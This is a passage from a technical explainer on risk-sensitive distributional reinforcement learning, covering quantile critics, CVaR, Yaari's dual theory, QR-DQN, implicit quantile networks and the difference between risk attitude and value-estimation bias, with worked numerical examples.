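As with ranges, an action whose quantile function is nowhere below another's scores at least as high under every distortion function, because h never decreases and so no weight is negative. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also states the converse, that an action scoring at least as high under every distortion function has a quantile function at least as high everywhere. A higher score under a single h does not establish this. Liu and colleagues also allow distortion functions that decrease in places, which can penalise spread but may lower an action's score when some of its returns improve.

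When quantile functions cross, the designer has to pick h, and one way is to infer it from a person's choices. Liu and colleagues prove that if neither of two distortion functions is a non-negative multiple of the other, they rank some pair of gambles differently. Wang(−0.75) and Pow(−2) both rank A above B and B above C, so those comparisons can't distinguish them. Offering a choice between B and a guaranteed 4 would, because B scores 4.19 under Wang and 3.75 under Pow.

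Their method uses a series of such questions. In each, the person sees two portfolios, with the loss at every tenth of cumulative probability, and says which they prefer. After each answer, the program updates its probabilities for a finite list of candidate functions, allowing for the chance that the person answered inconsistently. Because the questions state the distributions, a cautious answer is less likely than cautious everyday behaviour to come from wrong beliefs about the odds.

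### Expected utility and Yaari's dual theory

An agent that maximises expected utility transforms only the payments, while an agent with a distortion function transforms only the probabilities. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, showed that using a distortion function follows from changing one axiom of expected utility theory.

That axiom is independence. If an agent prefers X to Y, it must still choose X when a coin toss decides whether it gets its chosen option or a third option Z, since Z is the same in both cases. Yaari's replacement axiom mixes the payments themselves. The agent receives, for example, half of X's payment plus half of Z's, with the payments paired in order from worst to best. The quantile function of the mixture is then the average of the two quantile functions. Any score of the form ∫ F⁻¹ dh satisfies this axiom, because the score of the average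 is the average of the scores.

In Yaari's representation theorem, as the Experimental Economics Center (2006) summarises it, the value of a random payment is the integral of f(G(t)) over t from 0 to 1, where G(t) is the probability that the payment exceeds t. Because f acts on the probability of exceeding t, risk aversion corresponds to a convex f. In terms of the function h used so far, f(p) = 1 − h(1 − p).

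An example shows what each theory keeps and gives up. One option pays 4 for certain, and the other pays 6 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Each option can be offered alone, offered in a coin toss where the other outcome is a certain 10, or changed by averaging its payment with 10.

| Scoring rule and mixture | Certain 4 | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range [0, 0.5], alone | 4 | 3.6 | certain 4 |
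| Range [0, 0.5], coin toss with 10 | 4 | 4.8 | gamble |
| Range [0, 0.5], payment averaged with 10 | 7 | 6.8 | certain 4 |
| Square-root utility, alone | 2.00 | 1.96 | certain 4 |
| Square-root utility, coin toss with 10 | 2.58 | 2.56 | certain 4 |
| Square-root utility, payment averaged with 10 | 2.65 | 2.71 | gamble |

The agent with the range [0, 0.5] violates independence. When the gamble stands alone, zeros make up two fifths of the worst half of its distribution, and the score is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. With the coin toss, the tens take up the upper half of the distribution, so the worst half contains all of the gamble's outcomes. Zeros make up only a fifth of that half, and the score rises to 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The certain 4 scores 4 in both cases, so adding the coin toss reverses the agent's preference.

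Square-root utility has the opposite weakness. The agent's preference stays the same under the coin toss but can change when the payments change, because the curve is flatter at higher payments and the agent becomes more willing to gamble. Under a distortion function, adding the same amount to every payment or multiplying every payment by the same positive number never changes the choice.

Dabney and colleagues call the two approaches fundamentally equivalent, but no utility function can reproduce the first two rows of the table. If the certain 4 has the higher expected utility on its own, it must also have it after the coin toss, since the toss halves both expected utilities and adds the same amount to each. The two approaches coincide for the mean and can lead to the same choice in many particular cases, but they represent different kinds of preference.

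People often violate independence, most famously in the Allais paradox, and Yaari examined whether the dual theory could resolve these violations. Rank-dependent models combine expected utility and the dual theory by transforming both payments and probabilities. *Dual Betweenness* explains that the weight of an outcome in these models depends on its rank among the others, and that Yaari's theory is the version with a linear utility function.

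An agent that acts more than once may choose differently before and after the coin toss. Before the toss, an agent with the range [0, 0.5] would commit to the gamble. If the toss then rules out the 10 and the agent can choose again, it takes the certain 4. This reversal can undermine its plan for a whole episode.

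## How the return distribution is learned

The scores described so far assume that the agent knows each action's quantile function. In practice, the agent estimates this function from experience, using a learned model called the critic. Most methods update the critic after every step instead of finishing many episodes and recording their returns. To do this, they use an equation that links the return distribution of one state to those of the states that follow.

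### The distributional Bellman equation

For a fixed policy, the return from taking action a in state x is the first reward plus the discounted return from the next state. Bellemare and colleagues write this as

Z(x, a) =ᴰ R(x, a) + γZ(X′, A′)

where X′ is the random next state and A′ is the action that the policy takes there. The raised D stands for equality in distribution. The two sides take each value with the same probability, but they need not be the same number on any one occasion, just as two fair dice have the same distribution and usually show different faces. In the earlier coin-flipping example, the return is uniform between 0 and 2 and γ is 1/2. Half of such a return is uniform between 0 and 1. Adding a first reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability makes it uniform between 0 and 2 again, so the equation holds.

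In a two-step example of an update, an action gives a reward of 2 and leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the discount factor γ is 1/2. The episode ends after one more step, which gives a reward of 0 or 8 with equal probability from state 1 and always 4 from state 2. Discounting turns state 1's possible returns of 0 and 8 into 0 and 4, and state 2's return of 4 into 2. Adding the first reward makes them 2 and 6 for state 1 and 4 for state 2. Mixing the two distributions in equal parts gives the action's return distribution: 2 with probability 0.25, 4 with probability 0.5 and 6 with probability 0.25.

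The mean of this distribution is 4. The ordinary Bellman equation computes it directly from the mean of the next returns, as 2 + 1/2 × 4. The same calculation fails for CVaR. At level 0.25, CVaR is 0 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, an average of 2, so the calculation gives 2 + 1/2 × 2 = 3. However, the worst quarter of the action's returns averages 2. A cautious agent therefore needs distributions, even if it uses only one number from each.

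### Why repeated updates converge

At the start of training the distributions on the right-hand side are guesses, so the agent computes each new guess from an old one. To show that the guesses improve, one needs a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance compares two quantile functions at every fraction:

W_p(F, G) = (∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(τ) − G⁻¹(τ)|^p dτ)^(1/p)

For p = 1 the distance is the area between the two curves, and for p = ∞ it is the largest gap between them. Action A from the earlier sections always returns 5, while B returns 2, 6 or 10 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The gaps between their returns are 3, 1 and 5, so W₁ is 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.5 and W_∞ is 5.

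Let the distance between two critics be the largest Wasserstein distance between their return distributions over all states and actions. Bellemare and colleagues prove that updating both critics once multiplies this distance by at most γ. This is because discounting multiplies the distance between two return distributions by γ, and adding the same independent reward to both returns cannot increase it. Mixing over next states cannot produce a distance larger than the largest one among those states.

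A contraction is a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1. It has exactly one fixed point, which the map leaves unchanged, and repeated updates approach that point from any starting guess. Here the fixed point is the true set of return distributions. At γ = 0.9, 44 updates reduce the initial error to less than 1% of its size.

The result depends on the choice of distance and does not hold for total variation, which measures how much probability two distributions place differently. If one critic predicts a return of 0 with certainty and the other predicts 1 with certainty, their total variation distance is 1. Discounting changes the second prediction to γ, but the two distributions still share no value, so the distance is still 1. Wasserstein distance also suits risk attitudes, because if two quantile functions differ by at most 0.1 at every fraction, their scores over any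 range of fractions differ by at most 0.1.

### When the agent also improves its policy

An agent that is learning what to do has no fixed policy. The control version of the equation replaces A′ with the action that has the highest mean return in the next state:

Z(x, a) ← R(x, a) + γZ(X′, a\*), where a\* maximises E[Z(X′, a′)] over a′

Bellemare and colleagues prove that the means still converge to the best achievable means, with the error again shrinking by a factor γ per update. The full distributions need not converge, because several optimal policies can share a mean. In their example, a first state leads without reward to a second, where one action gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both actions have a mean of 0, so both are optimal. Suppose ties are broken in favor of the random reward when the current distribution at the first state is a certain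 0, and in favor of the certain 0 otherwise. The distribution at the first state then switches with every update, so its mean remains 0 but its CVaR at level 0.25 alternates between 0 and −1 forever.

A fixed order of preference among tied policies prevents this. With a single optimal policy, the distributions also converge eventually, because the agent picks the right actions once its estimates of the means are accurate enough. Until then, small errors can have large effects. If the gamble pays 1.01 or −0.99, its mean is 0.01 higher than the certain 0. An agent that underestimates this mean by 0.02 chooses the certain 0, and its distribution at the first state is then wrong by a Wasserstein distance of 1. Bellemare and colleagues left open whether such instability occurs in practice. Their guarantee also covers only agents that choose the next action by its mean return, not by a risk measure.

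### Quantile regression

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution exactly. In the coin-flipping example, the sum of the first ten rewards already has 1,024 possible values. Quantile methods store only some points of the quantile function and learn them by quantile regression.

The mean of a distribution is the number that minimises the expected squared error. A quantile minimises an absolute error that has different weights on its two sides. For an estimate q and an observed return z, the loss at fraction τ is

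- τ(z − q) if z is at least q, so that the estimate is too low or exact
- (1 − τ)(q − z) if z is below q, so that the estimate is too high

At τ = 0.9, the loss penalises an underestimate nine times as much per unit as an overestimate, which pushes the estimate up. Calculating the expected loss for action B confirms that the quantile minimises it.

| Estimate q | Loss at τ = 0.2 | Loss at τ = 0.5 | Loss at τ = 0.9 |
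|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **0.8** | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.0 | **0.4** |

The lowest losses are at 2, 6 and 10, which are B's quantiles at these fractions. Raising q slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per unit for every return below q and reduces it by τ per unit for every return above q. These changes cancel when a share τ of returns lies below q, so the loss is lowest there. At τ = 0.25, where B's quantile function jumps, every estimate from 2 to 6 has the same loss.

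*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) gives the correct formula for the quantile regression loss, but the sentence describing it swaps the weights on overestimation and underestimation. Code that followed the sentence would learn the quantile at 1 − τ, not τ. An agent meant to be cautious by averaging over the range [0, 0.25] would then average its best returns instead of its worst.

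The agent can minimise this loss one return at a time. With a step size of 0.01 and τ = 0.1, it raises the estimate by 0.001 after a return at or above it and lowers it by 0.009 after a return below it. The moves balance when one return in ten falls below the estimate. Quantile temporal-difference learning uses the same rule, but instead of waiting for the full return, it uses the observed reward plus a discounted quantile from the next state. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) proves that a version with a separate table entry for each state converges with probability 1, though possibly to one of several fixed points, because some quantiles have more than one valid value.

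The size of each update does not depend on how far the return is from the estimate, so one extreme return cannot shift the estimate far. This can help even when only the mean is needed. Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, compared the average of 128 learned quantiles with ordinary temporal-difference learning in nine small environments. After 1,000 updates, the quantile method had lower error where rewards had heavy tails or where only the transitions were random. Ordinary temporal-difference learning was far more accurate in the fully deterministic environment.

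### QR-DQN

The 2017 paper by Dabney and colleagues combines quantile regression with the deep agent DQN. The resulting agent, QR-DQN, outputs N returns for each action and gives each a probability of 1/N. Bellemare and colleagues' earlier agent, C51, instead learned the probabilities of 51 fixed returns, so its designers had to guess the range of returns in advance.

Output i estimates the quantile at the fraction (2i − 1)/(2N), the midpoint of the i-th of N equal intervals between 0 and 1. With four outputs, the fractions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and B's quantiles at those fractions are 2, 6, 6 and 10. Using the midpoints minimizes the W₁ error when N equally likely values approximate the return distribution.

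After each transition, the agent finds the next action with the highest average output. It discounts that action's N outputs and adds the reward, which gives N targets. It then compares every target j with every current output i:

δᵢⱼ = r + γθⱼ(x′, a\*) − θᵢ(x, a)

The Atari experiments use N = 200, which gives 40,000 errors per transition. The loss for output i is the average quantile loss of its 200 errors, and the total loss is the sum over all outputs.

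Dabney and colleagues suspected that the quantile loss's sharp corner at zero might hinder a neural network, because the gradient stays the same size however small the error becomes. They also tried a Huber version, which is quadratic for errors smaller than a threshold κ and linear for larger ones, with the same weights τ and 1 − τ. Both versions of the resulting agent, QR-DQN, chose the action with the highest estimated mean return. Across 57 Atari games, QR-DQN reached a median score of 199% of the human baseline with the plain loss and 211% with the Huber loss at κ = 1, compared with 178% for C51.

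They also proved that, for a fixed policy, an exact Bellman update followed by rounding to N quantiles is still a contraction in W_∞. This does not hold for W_p with finite p.

### Implicit quantile networks

QR-DQN learns the quantile function only at N fixed fractions. The implicit quantile network of Dabney and colleagues instead takes the fraction τ as an input, so it can estimate any quantile. Because a single number is a weak input for a large network, the network first expands τ into 64 cosines, cos(πiτ), which vary with τ at different rates. A learned layer converts these cosines into a vector of the same length as the network's feature vector for the game screen. The network multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and its remaining layers convert the product into the τ-quantile of each action's return.

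The paper numbers the cosines from i = 0 to 63. A comment in the code of PFRL, a library of reinforcement learning agents, corrects this to 1 to 64, citing personal communication. The cosine for i = 0 equals 1 at every τ, so it would give the network no information about the fraction.

Training involves three sets of random fractions:

- N fractions pick the quantiles of the current action that the update will correct.
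- N′ fractions pick quantiles of the next action's return, which serve as targets.
- K fractions estimate each action's score when the agent chooses an action.

The agent computes all N × N′ pairwise errors and applies the Huber quantile loss, as in QR-DQN. It draws the N fractions for the current estimate and the N′ fractions for the target from the whole of [0, 1], even if it is risk-averse or risk-seeking. Its risk attitude affects only the K fractions it uses to choose actions. Restricting the target fractions as well would change the distribution that the critic learns.

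Dabney and colleagues varied N and N′ between 1 and 64 on six Atari games. Larger values of both sped up early learning, but raising N′ above 8 made little difference in the long run. Even with N = N′ = 1, the agent's long-run score was about three times that of DQN. According to the PFRL code, the main experiments used N = N′ = 64. Across all 57 games, the risk-neutral version had a median score of 218%, compared with 193% for QR-DQN in the same comparison.

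### Reading a range from the critic

To compute CVaR from QR-DQN, the agent averages the outputs whose fractions are at most α. With 200 outputs, α = 0.25 covers 50 of them, but α = 0.01 covers only two. With 32 outputs, the lowest fraction is 1/64, or about 0.016, so α = 0.01 covers none. If the agent used the lowest output anyway, it would tend to underestimate the danger, because that output estimates the 0.016-quantile, which is at least as high as every quantile that CVaR averages at α = 0.01.

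Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, bound the error from rounding return distributions to N quantiles in undiscounted episodes of H steps. Each rounding introduces a W₁ error of at most the width of the range of returns divided by 2N, and the errors from all H steps can add up. For CVaR, the bound is multiplied by 1/α, the weight CVaR gives each quantile it averages. This factor rises from 4 at α = 0.25 to 10 at α = 0.1, so the same guarantee requires two and a half times as many quantiles. In a chain of 70 steps with random rewards of 0 or 1, the measured CVaR errors grew with the square of the number of steps, as the bound predicts, but were several times smaller than the bound.

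With an implicit quantile network, the agent can draw all K fractions from [0, α], however small α is. But when α is small, the critic may have had little training in that range. On average, fewer than one of the 64 fractions in a training update falls below 0.01.

Random fractions also make the choice of action noisy, as in the earlier example with 32 draws. According to the PFRL documentation, this happens even during evaluation. PFRL's option for deterministic action choice instead uses K evenly spaced fractions from 0 to 1, including both endpoints. The critic's estimates are likely to be poor at the endpoints, so the midpoint grid described earlier seems better. For a cautious agent, multiplying the midpoints by α spaces them evenly in [0, α].

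### Errors in the learned quantiles

Some error remains however long the critic trains, because the stored quantiles do not contain enough information to compute the next update exactly. Suppose the critic stores only medians, and there is no discounting. An action gives no immediate reward and leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. State 1 always returns 0, and state 2 has a median return of 10. If state 2 always returns 10, the action's median return is also 10. But if state 2 returns 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, its median is the same, but the action returns 0 with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the action's median is 0. The critic computes 10 in both cases, which is wrong in the second.

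Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of statistics Bellman closed if its values at the next states are always enough to update it. The mean is closed, as are the mean and variance together, but a finite set of quantiles is not. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that storing additional statistics alongside the quantiles does not make the set closed.

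More quantiles reduce the error. The 2019 paper proves that the average error of K learned quantiles shrinks in proportion to 1/K if rewards are bounded. The 2023 study of value estimation by Rowland and colleagues gives a maximum error of (R_max − R_min)/(2m(1 − γ)²) for the mean of m quantiles. With 200 quantiles and rewards between 0 and 1, this maximum is 0.25 at γ = 0.9, where returns lie between 0 and 10. At γ = 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100 and the maximum is 25, which is a weak guarantee.

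Errors in the tails can change even a risk-neutral agent's choice. In an example from the 2019 paper, one action's reward has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and a long tail of high rewards. The other action's reward is 1.85 minus an exponential variable with the same mean, so it has a mean of 0.85 and a long tail of low rewards. Three quantiles, at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, miss most of both tails. Averaging them gives estimated means of 0.89 for the first action and 0.96 for the second, so the agent picks the worse one. Five quantiles are enough for it to pick the better one.

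The Huber loss also introduces a bias, which matters most to cautious agents. Suppose the last state of a chain pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the critic stores quantiles at 0.25 and 0.75. The correct values are 0 and 1. With κ = 1, every error falls in the squared part of the loss, and the minimisers are 0.25 and 0.75. With no reward or discounting in between, the estimates for the previous state converge to 0.375 and 0.625. One state earlier, they are 0.4375 and 0.5625. The mean is correct throughout, but the spread halves at every step, so a risk several steps away almost disappears from the estimate. The bias is small if returns differ by much more than κ.

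Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, show a similar loss of spread in an implicit quantile network trained on a chain of four states. To restore the spread, they return to the plain quantile loss and add a correction to each target. In its simplest form, the correction is ε(2τ − 1), which lowers the quantiles below the median and raises those above it. It averages to zero over [0, 1], so it leaves the mean unchanged, but it lowers each target's contribution to CVaR at level 0.25 by 0.75ε. The correction would also widen the distribution of a deterministic return, which should have no spread. They reduce ε during training, which should limit this side effect.

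Estimates of extreme quantiles also converge slowly. The lowest of 200 quantiles is at τ = 0.0025, so only one return in 400 should fall below it. If its estimate is far too low, each update raises it by only 0.0025 times the step size. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that updates to extreme quantiles are less noisy, which partly compensates for this slow correction. For m quantiles and T updates of every state, with suitably decreasing step sizes, the largest error is roughly proportional to √(m/T). Reaching the same accuracy with 200 quantiles as with 32 therefore takes about six times as many updates. The proof requires a table of states and smooth reward distributions, so it does not cover deep networks. A constant step size leaves a permanent error roughly proportional to the square root of the step size.

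Learned quantiles can be out of order. A true quantile function never falls as τ rises, but neither QR-DQN nor the implicit quantile network enforces this, so the output at 0.1 may be higher than the output at 0.2. The order does not affect the mean of QR-DQN's outputs, but it can affect the average over a range of τ. For example, if four outputs in order of τ are 3, 1, 6 and 8, the CVaR at level 0.25 is 3 when computed from the first output but 1 when computed from the lowest. Sorting QR-DQN's outputs before averaging corrects the order and cannot increase the largest error. With an implicit quantile network, sorting helps only if the agent draws fractions from the whole unit interval, because draws from [0, α] miss any low value that the network has wrongly placed above α.

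## Risk attitude and value estimation told apart

A learned quantile function is a prediction that observed returns can prove wrong. Suppose the critic estimates that the 0.1-quantile of an action's return is 3. If the agent takes that action many times and follows the same policy afterwards, about one return in ten should fall below 3. If three in ten do, the estimate is too high. An estimate of the average of the worst quarter of returns can be tested similarly.

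A risk attitude only ranks these predictions, so it cannot be proved wrong by observed returns. In the running example, action A always returns 5, and action B returns 2, 6 or 10 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The agent can confirm from experience that B has a mean of 6 and that its worst quarter of returns averages 2, but not whether it should compare A's 5 with the 6 or the 2.

The two are easy to confuse in a program, because a restricted range of quantile fractions can enter at three places:

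- when the agent chooses the action that it will take
- when the critic's update chooses the next action, whose predicted returns serve as targets
- when the update chooses which quantiles of that next action to use as targets

Only a range on the target quantiles distorts the prediction itself.

### A range used only for acting

The simplest arrangement trains the critic as if the agent were risk-neutral and applies the quantile range only when the agent acts. Zhang and colleagues describe robot navigation systems of this kind, which switch to CVaR only at deployment. The same critic then works for every risk attitude, so the designer can change α without retraining.

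The drawback is that the critic predicts the returns of a policy the agent does not follow. Suppose an agent can stop and collect 4.5, or continue to a state that offers action A, which returns 5, and action B, which returns 2, 6 or 10. B has the higher mean, so a neutral update uses B's returns as the targets for continuing. An agent with the range [0, 0.25] scores continuing at 2 and stops, although it would have picked A and received 5 if it had continued. *FineFT* (2025), a paper on futures trading, objects more generally that updates based on the next action's mean give only sub-optimal solutions for other risk measures.

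This critic's prediction is correct for the policy that takes B, so a fair test has to use that policy. Testing it against the cautious agent's own returns would make the prediction seem wrong, since continuing always leads to 5 for that agent.

### A range used for the next action too

The agent avoids this mistake if the update also uses the restricted range to choose the next action. A then supplies the target, the critic predicts a guaranteed 5 for continuing, and the agent continues. Dabney and colleagues define their implicit quantile network this way, with one risk-sensitive policy choosing both the agent's action and the next action in the target, while the target fractions stay unrestricted.

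The quantile range now affects which policy the critic evaluates, but the learned distribution is still a prediction that we can check against observed returns. The critic is trained for one risk attitude, so a different α requires more training. Even an accurate critic does not guarantee that these action choices achieve the best possible CVaR over the whole episode.

Agents with continuous actions, such as steering angles, usually have a second network, the actor, that outputs the action. In *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) train the critic on uniform fractions and apply the risk measure only to the actor's objective. The actor also supplies the next action in the critic's targets. In *DSAC*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise apply the risk measure only to the actor.

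In a simulated car task, the agent that Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained for CVaR at level α = 0.1 stopped accelerating before the risky region. Its mean return and its CVaR were both 48.0. A risk-neutral agent reached the goal sooner and had a mean of 79.8, but its CVaR was 15.6. A third agent, WCPG, drove like the risk-neutral one even though it is designed to be cautious. It models the return as a normal distribution, which may describe rare large penalties too poorly for a cautious rule to respond to them. If so, the problem was its estimate of the return distribution, and a smaller α might not have helped.

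### A range on the target quantiles

Suppose an agent tosses two fair coins in turn, and each gives a reward of 0 or 1. Without discounting, the total reward is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its mean is 1. The lower half of the distribution is equal parts zeros and ones, so it averages 0.5.

Before the second toss, only one coin remains, and the critic correctly learns that the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The lower half of that distribution contains only 0. If the update for the first toss uses only this lower half, its targets are the first coin's payment plus 0. The critic then learns that the whole game pays 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a lower-half average of 0. Adding more coins at the start repeats this calculation, so the learned distribution stays the same.

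| Coins | True mean | True lower-half average | Learned mean | Learned lower-half average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.77 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 46.02 | 0.5 | 0 |

With n coins the true mean is n/2, but the learned mean is still 0.5. An agent with this critic would prefer a guaranteed 0.6 to the total from a hundred coins, even if it ranked actions by their means. The error soon shows up in observed returns, because a quarter of the totals in the two-coin game are 2, and the critic gives that total zero probability.

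Restricting the targets to the upper half causes the opposite error. Every coin after the first then counts as a certain 1, and the learned mean is n − 0.5.

Nested risk also applies a risk measure at every step, and in the coin game it gives the same score as the lower-half targets. The last coin's CVaR at level 0.5 is 0, and the CVaR of the first payment plus that 0 is again 0. But nested risk replaces the next state's distribution with a single number, while lower-half targets keep the lower half as a distribution, which updates at earlier states cut again.

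For example, suppose the return from a state is 0, 2, 6 or 8 with equal probability, and the step leading to that state is deterministic and gives no reward. The lower half of these returns averages 1, and the nested score one step earlier is also 1. With restricted targets, the critic learns a return of 0 or 2 for the earlier state, and the lower half of that distribution is 0. Each step of this kind halves the share of the original returns that the critic keeps.

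A designer may also adopt nested risk on purpose. *Distributional Method for Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Jaimungal and Martin, 2023) uses a learned distribution to find policies that score well on a nested risk measure. A nested score is not a forecast of the average return, so a different average does not show that the score is wrong, as it would for the coin critic, whose output was supposed to be a forecast.

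### Truncation as a correction for overestimation

Some methods deliberately lower their targets to offset overestimation. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the higher estimate averages 0.5. Updates then pass this excess on to earlier states.

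*Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020) reduces overestimation by dropping the highest target values. Five critics each predict 25 equally weighted returns for the next action. The update pools and sorts these 125 values, discards the highest, typically ten (about 8%), and uses the rest as targets for all five critics. The actor uses the average of all the critics' outputs without truncation, because the critics already learn from truncated targets.

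Truncation was judged by its accuracy. In a problem with a single state, where the true values could be computed, it had lower bias and variance than averaging several critics or taking their minimum. On simulated robots, the number of discarded values was chosen separately for each task. On one task, HalfCheetah, truncation scored about 18,100 on average, against 12,400 for soft actor-critic, the method it builds on. The right amount to discard depends on how wrong the critics are, not on how much a user fears losses.

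Kuznetsov and colleagues say that they use aleatoric uncertainty to control overestimation. But the overestimation comes partly from errors in the estimates, and truncation lowers any wide prediction, whatever made it wide. If the critic is accurate and the outcomes are random, truncation makes the estimate worse. Discarding the best 8% of the last coin's returns lowers its mean from 0.5 to 0.46, so the learned mean of the two-coin game falls from 1 to 0.96, and the shortfall grows with more coins. An agent trained this way would tend to avoid random futures, and an observer could take it for risk-averse. But its caution would depend on the length of the episode and on the amount of truncation, which is tuned to control overestimation.

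In *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, Özalp (2026) accepts such caution as a side effect of the main aim, which is again to prevent overestimation. The update takes the mean of the next value and subtracts β times the predicted standard deviation, which reflects only one step of randomness. With β = 1, each coin after the first adds its mean of 0.5 minus its standard deviation of 0.5, or zero, so the learned mean for n coins stays at 0.5, as it did with lower-half targets.

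Apart from a bonus for varied actions, this update has the form of a nested risk measure. The same formula can therefore be used to correct value estimates or to express a risk attitude, and whether a learned mean of 0.5 for a hundred coins is a fault depends only on which of these the designer intended.

### Optimism about unfamiliar actions

Özalp argues against basing pessimism on epistemic uncertainty, because this would keep the agent away from unfamiliar actions it ought to try. Exploration methods often favour unfamiliar actions, even if the final policy is meant to be cautious.

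Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, use optimism to find policies with a high CVaR quickly. If the agent has tried an action n times, they subtract c/√n from the estimated cumulative distribution function of that action's returns, stopping at zero. This moves probability from the worst returns to the highest possible return. The agent then picks the action with the best CVaR under the shifted distribution.

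Suppose the highest possible return is 20, c is 0.5, and the estimates for A and B are already right. After four trials of B, the shift is 0.25, which removes the entire worst quarter of B's return distribution. B's CVaR at level 0.25 rises from 2 to 6, so the agent prefers B to a well-tested A. After 25 trials, the shift is 0.1 and B's CVaR is 3.6, so the agent returns to A.

An agent that ranks actions by their best quarter of returns might behave similarly at first, but it would still prefer B to A after a million trials. Its optimism is a preference about random outcomes, while the shift reflects the agent's ignorance and shrinks as data accumulate. The schedules of Morimura and colleagues and of Lyu and Amato are somewhere between the two. They start with the best returns and end with the mean, so their optimism fades over time whether or not the agent has tried a particular action.

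The size of the shift comes from a statistical bound on how far an estimated distribution function can be from the true one. Keramati and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy in a finite environment, a large enough c makes the CVaR estimate very probably no lower than the true CVaR at every level α. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) applies the same kind of shift to entropic risk, a score based on exponential utility.

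They also tested the method in a simulator of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, on three virtual patients not used for tuning. The comparison agent also optimised CVaR but explored by occasionally taking random actions. During learning, the optimistic agent had a lower share of episodes with severely high or low blood sugar than the comparison agent for all three patients: 4.2% against 11.2%, 1.4% against 2.3%, and 1.7% against 3.3%. The optimistic agent was probably safer because it found a good cautious policy sooner.

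McCarthy and colleagues measure ignorance by the disagreement between critics that start from different random weights. For each quantile of the cost, exploration uses the critics' average minus a multiple of their standard deviation. If three critics put a high-cost quantile at 10, 14 and 18, the average is 14 and the standard deviation is about 3.3, so a multiple of 1 gives 10.7. As the critics' estimates converge, the value approaches their average. The agent computes CVaR from these lowered quantiles, so it still accounts for random variation in cost. Only the exploration policy uses the optimistic values, and the deployment policy remains risk-averse.

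In McCarthy and colleagues' maze, which had a short, risky route and a long, safe one, an ordinary risk-averse agent sometimes took neither. They attribute this to overestimated costs on the long route, which the agent had explored too little to correct. The optimistic version found the long route. If they had mistaken its early risk-taking for its risk attitude and deployed the exploration policy, the agent might have kept taking chances on routes it knew little about.

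Pessimism can help exploration too. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, 2022) reports that moderately pessimistic weights, which emphasise episodes that went badly, led to better exploration. In simulated safety tasks without cost limits, such weights could both reduce costs and raise total reward. A user who cares only about average return might therefore train with pessimistic weights.

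PAIQN, Zhang and colleagues' navigation agent, combines temporary exploration with a lasting risk attitude. During training it picks actions using random weights on the quantiles, but these gradually approach equal weights, and after a million steps only about 0.5% of the weight is still random. At deployment it acts cautiously, scoring each action by the least favourable weights within a fixed distance of equal ones.

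In the hardest marine setting, an ordinary implicit quantile network with neutral scoring reached the goal in 73.3% of trials. PAIQN reached it in 82.7% with neutral scoring and in 86.7% with cautious scoring. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from training. The other four points, from cautious scoring, amount to six of the 150 test layouts, so that benefit is less certain.

### Measuring the two uncertainties separately

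Several quantile critics allow separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a method from Clements and colleagues. The epistemic part is the variance of each quantile across the critics, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric part is the variance across the quantiles after each one is averaged over the critics. If one critic puts two quantiles at 0 and 10, and another puts them at 4 and 14, the variance between critics is 4 for each quantile. The averaged quantiles are 2 and 12, with a variance of 25. The two parts add up to 29, which is the variance of all four numbers.

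An agent's behaviour may not reveal whether it is avoiding random outcomes or uncertainty in its value estimates. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) penalises variance with two estimators. One measures how much the value estimates fluctuate along the agent's trajectories, and the other measures how much copies trained on random subsamples disagree. In a test environment, both versions steered around a puddle and cut the variance of returns by 40–50%. More data should separate the two estimators, because disagreement between copies tends to fade as data accumulates, while randomness in outcomes does not.

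Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately mix risk attitude with value estimation. At every step, they set the risk level using the error of a network trained to copy a fixed random network. This error is usually large in unfamiliar states. The method cut failure rates by up to a factor of seven in simulated locomotion tasks. Such an agent's risk attitude can change as it gains experience, even if the return distributions stay the same.

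### Asymmetric learning rates

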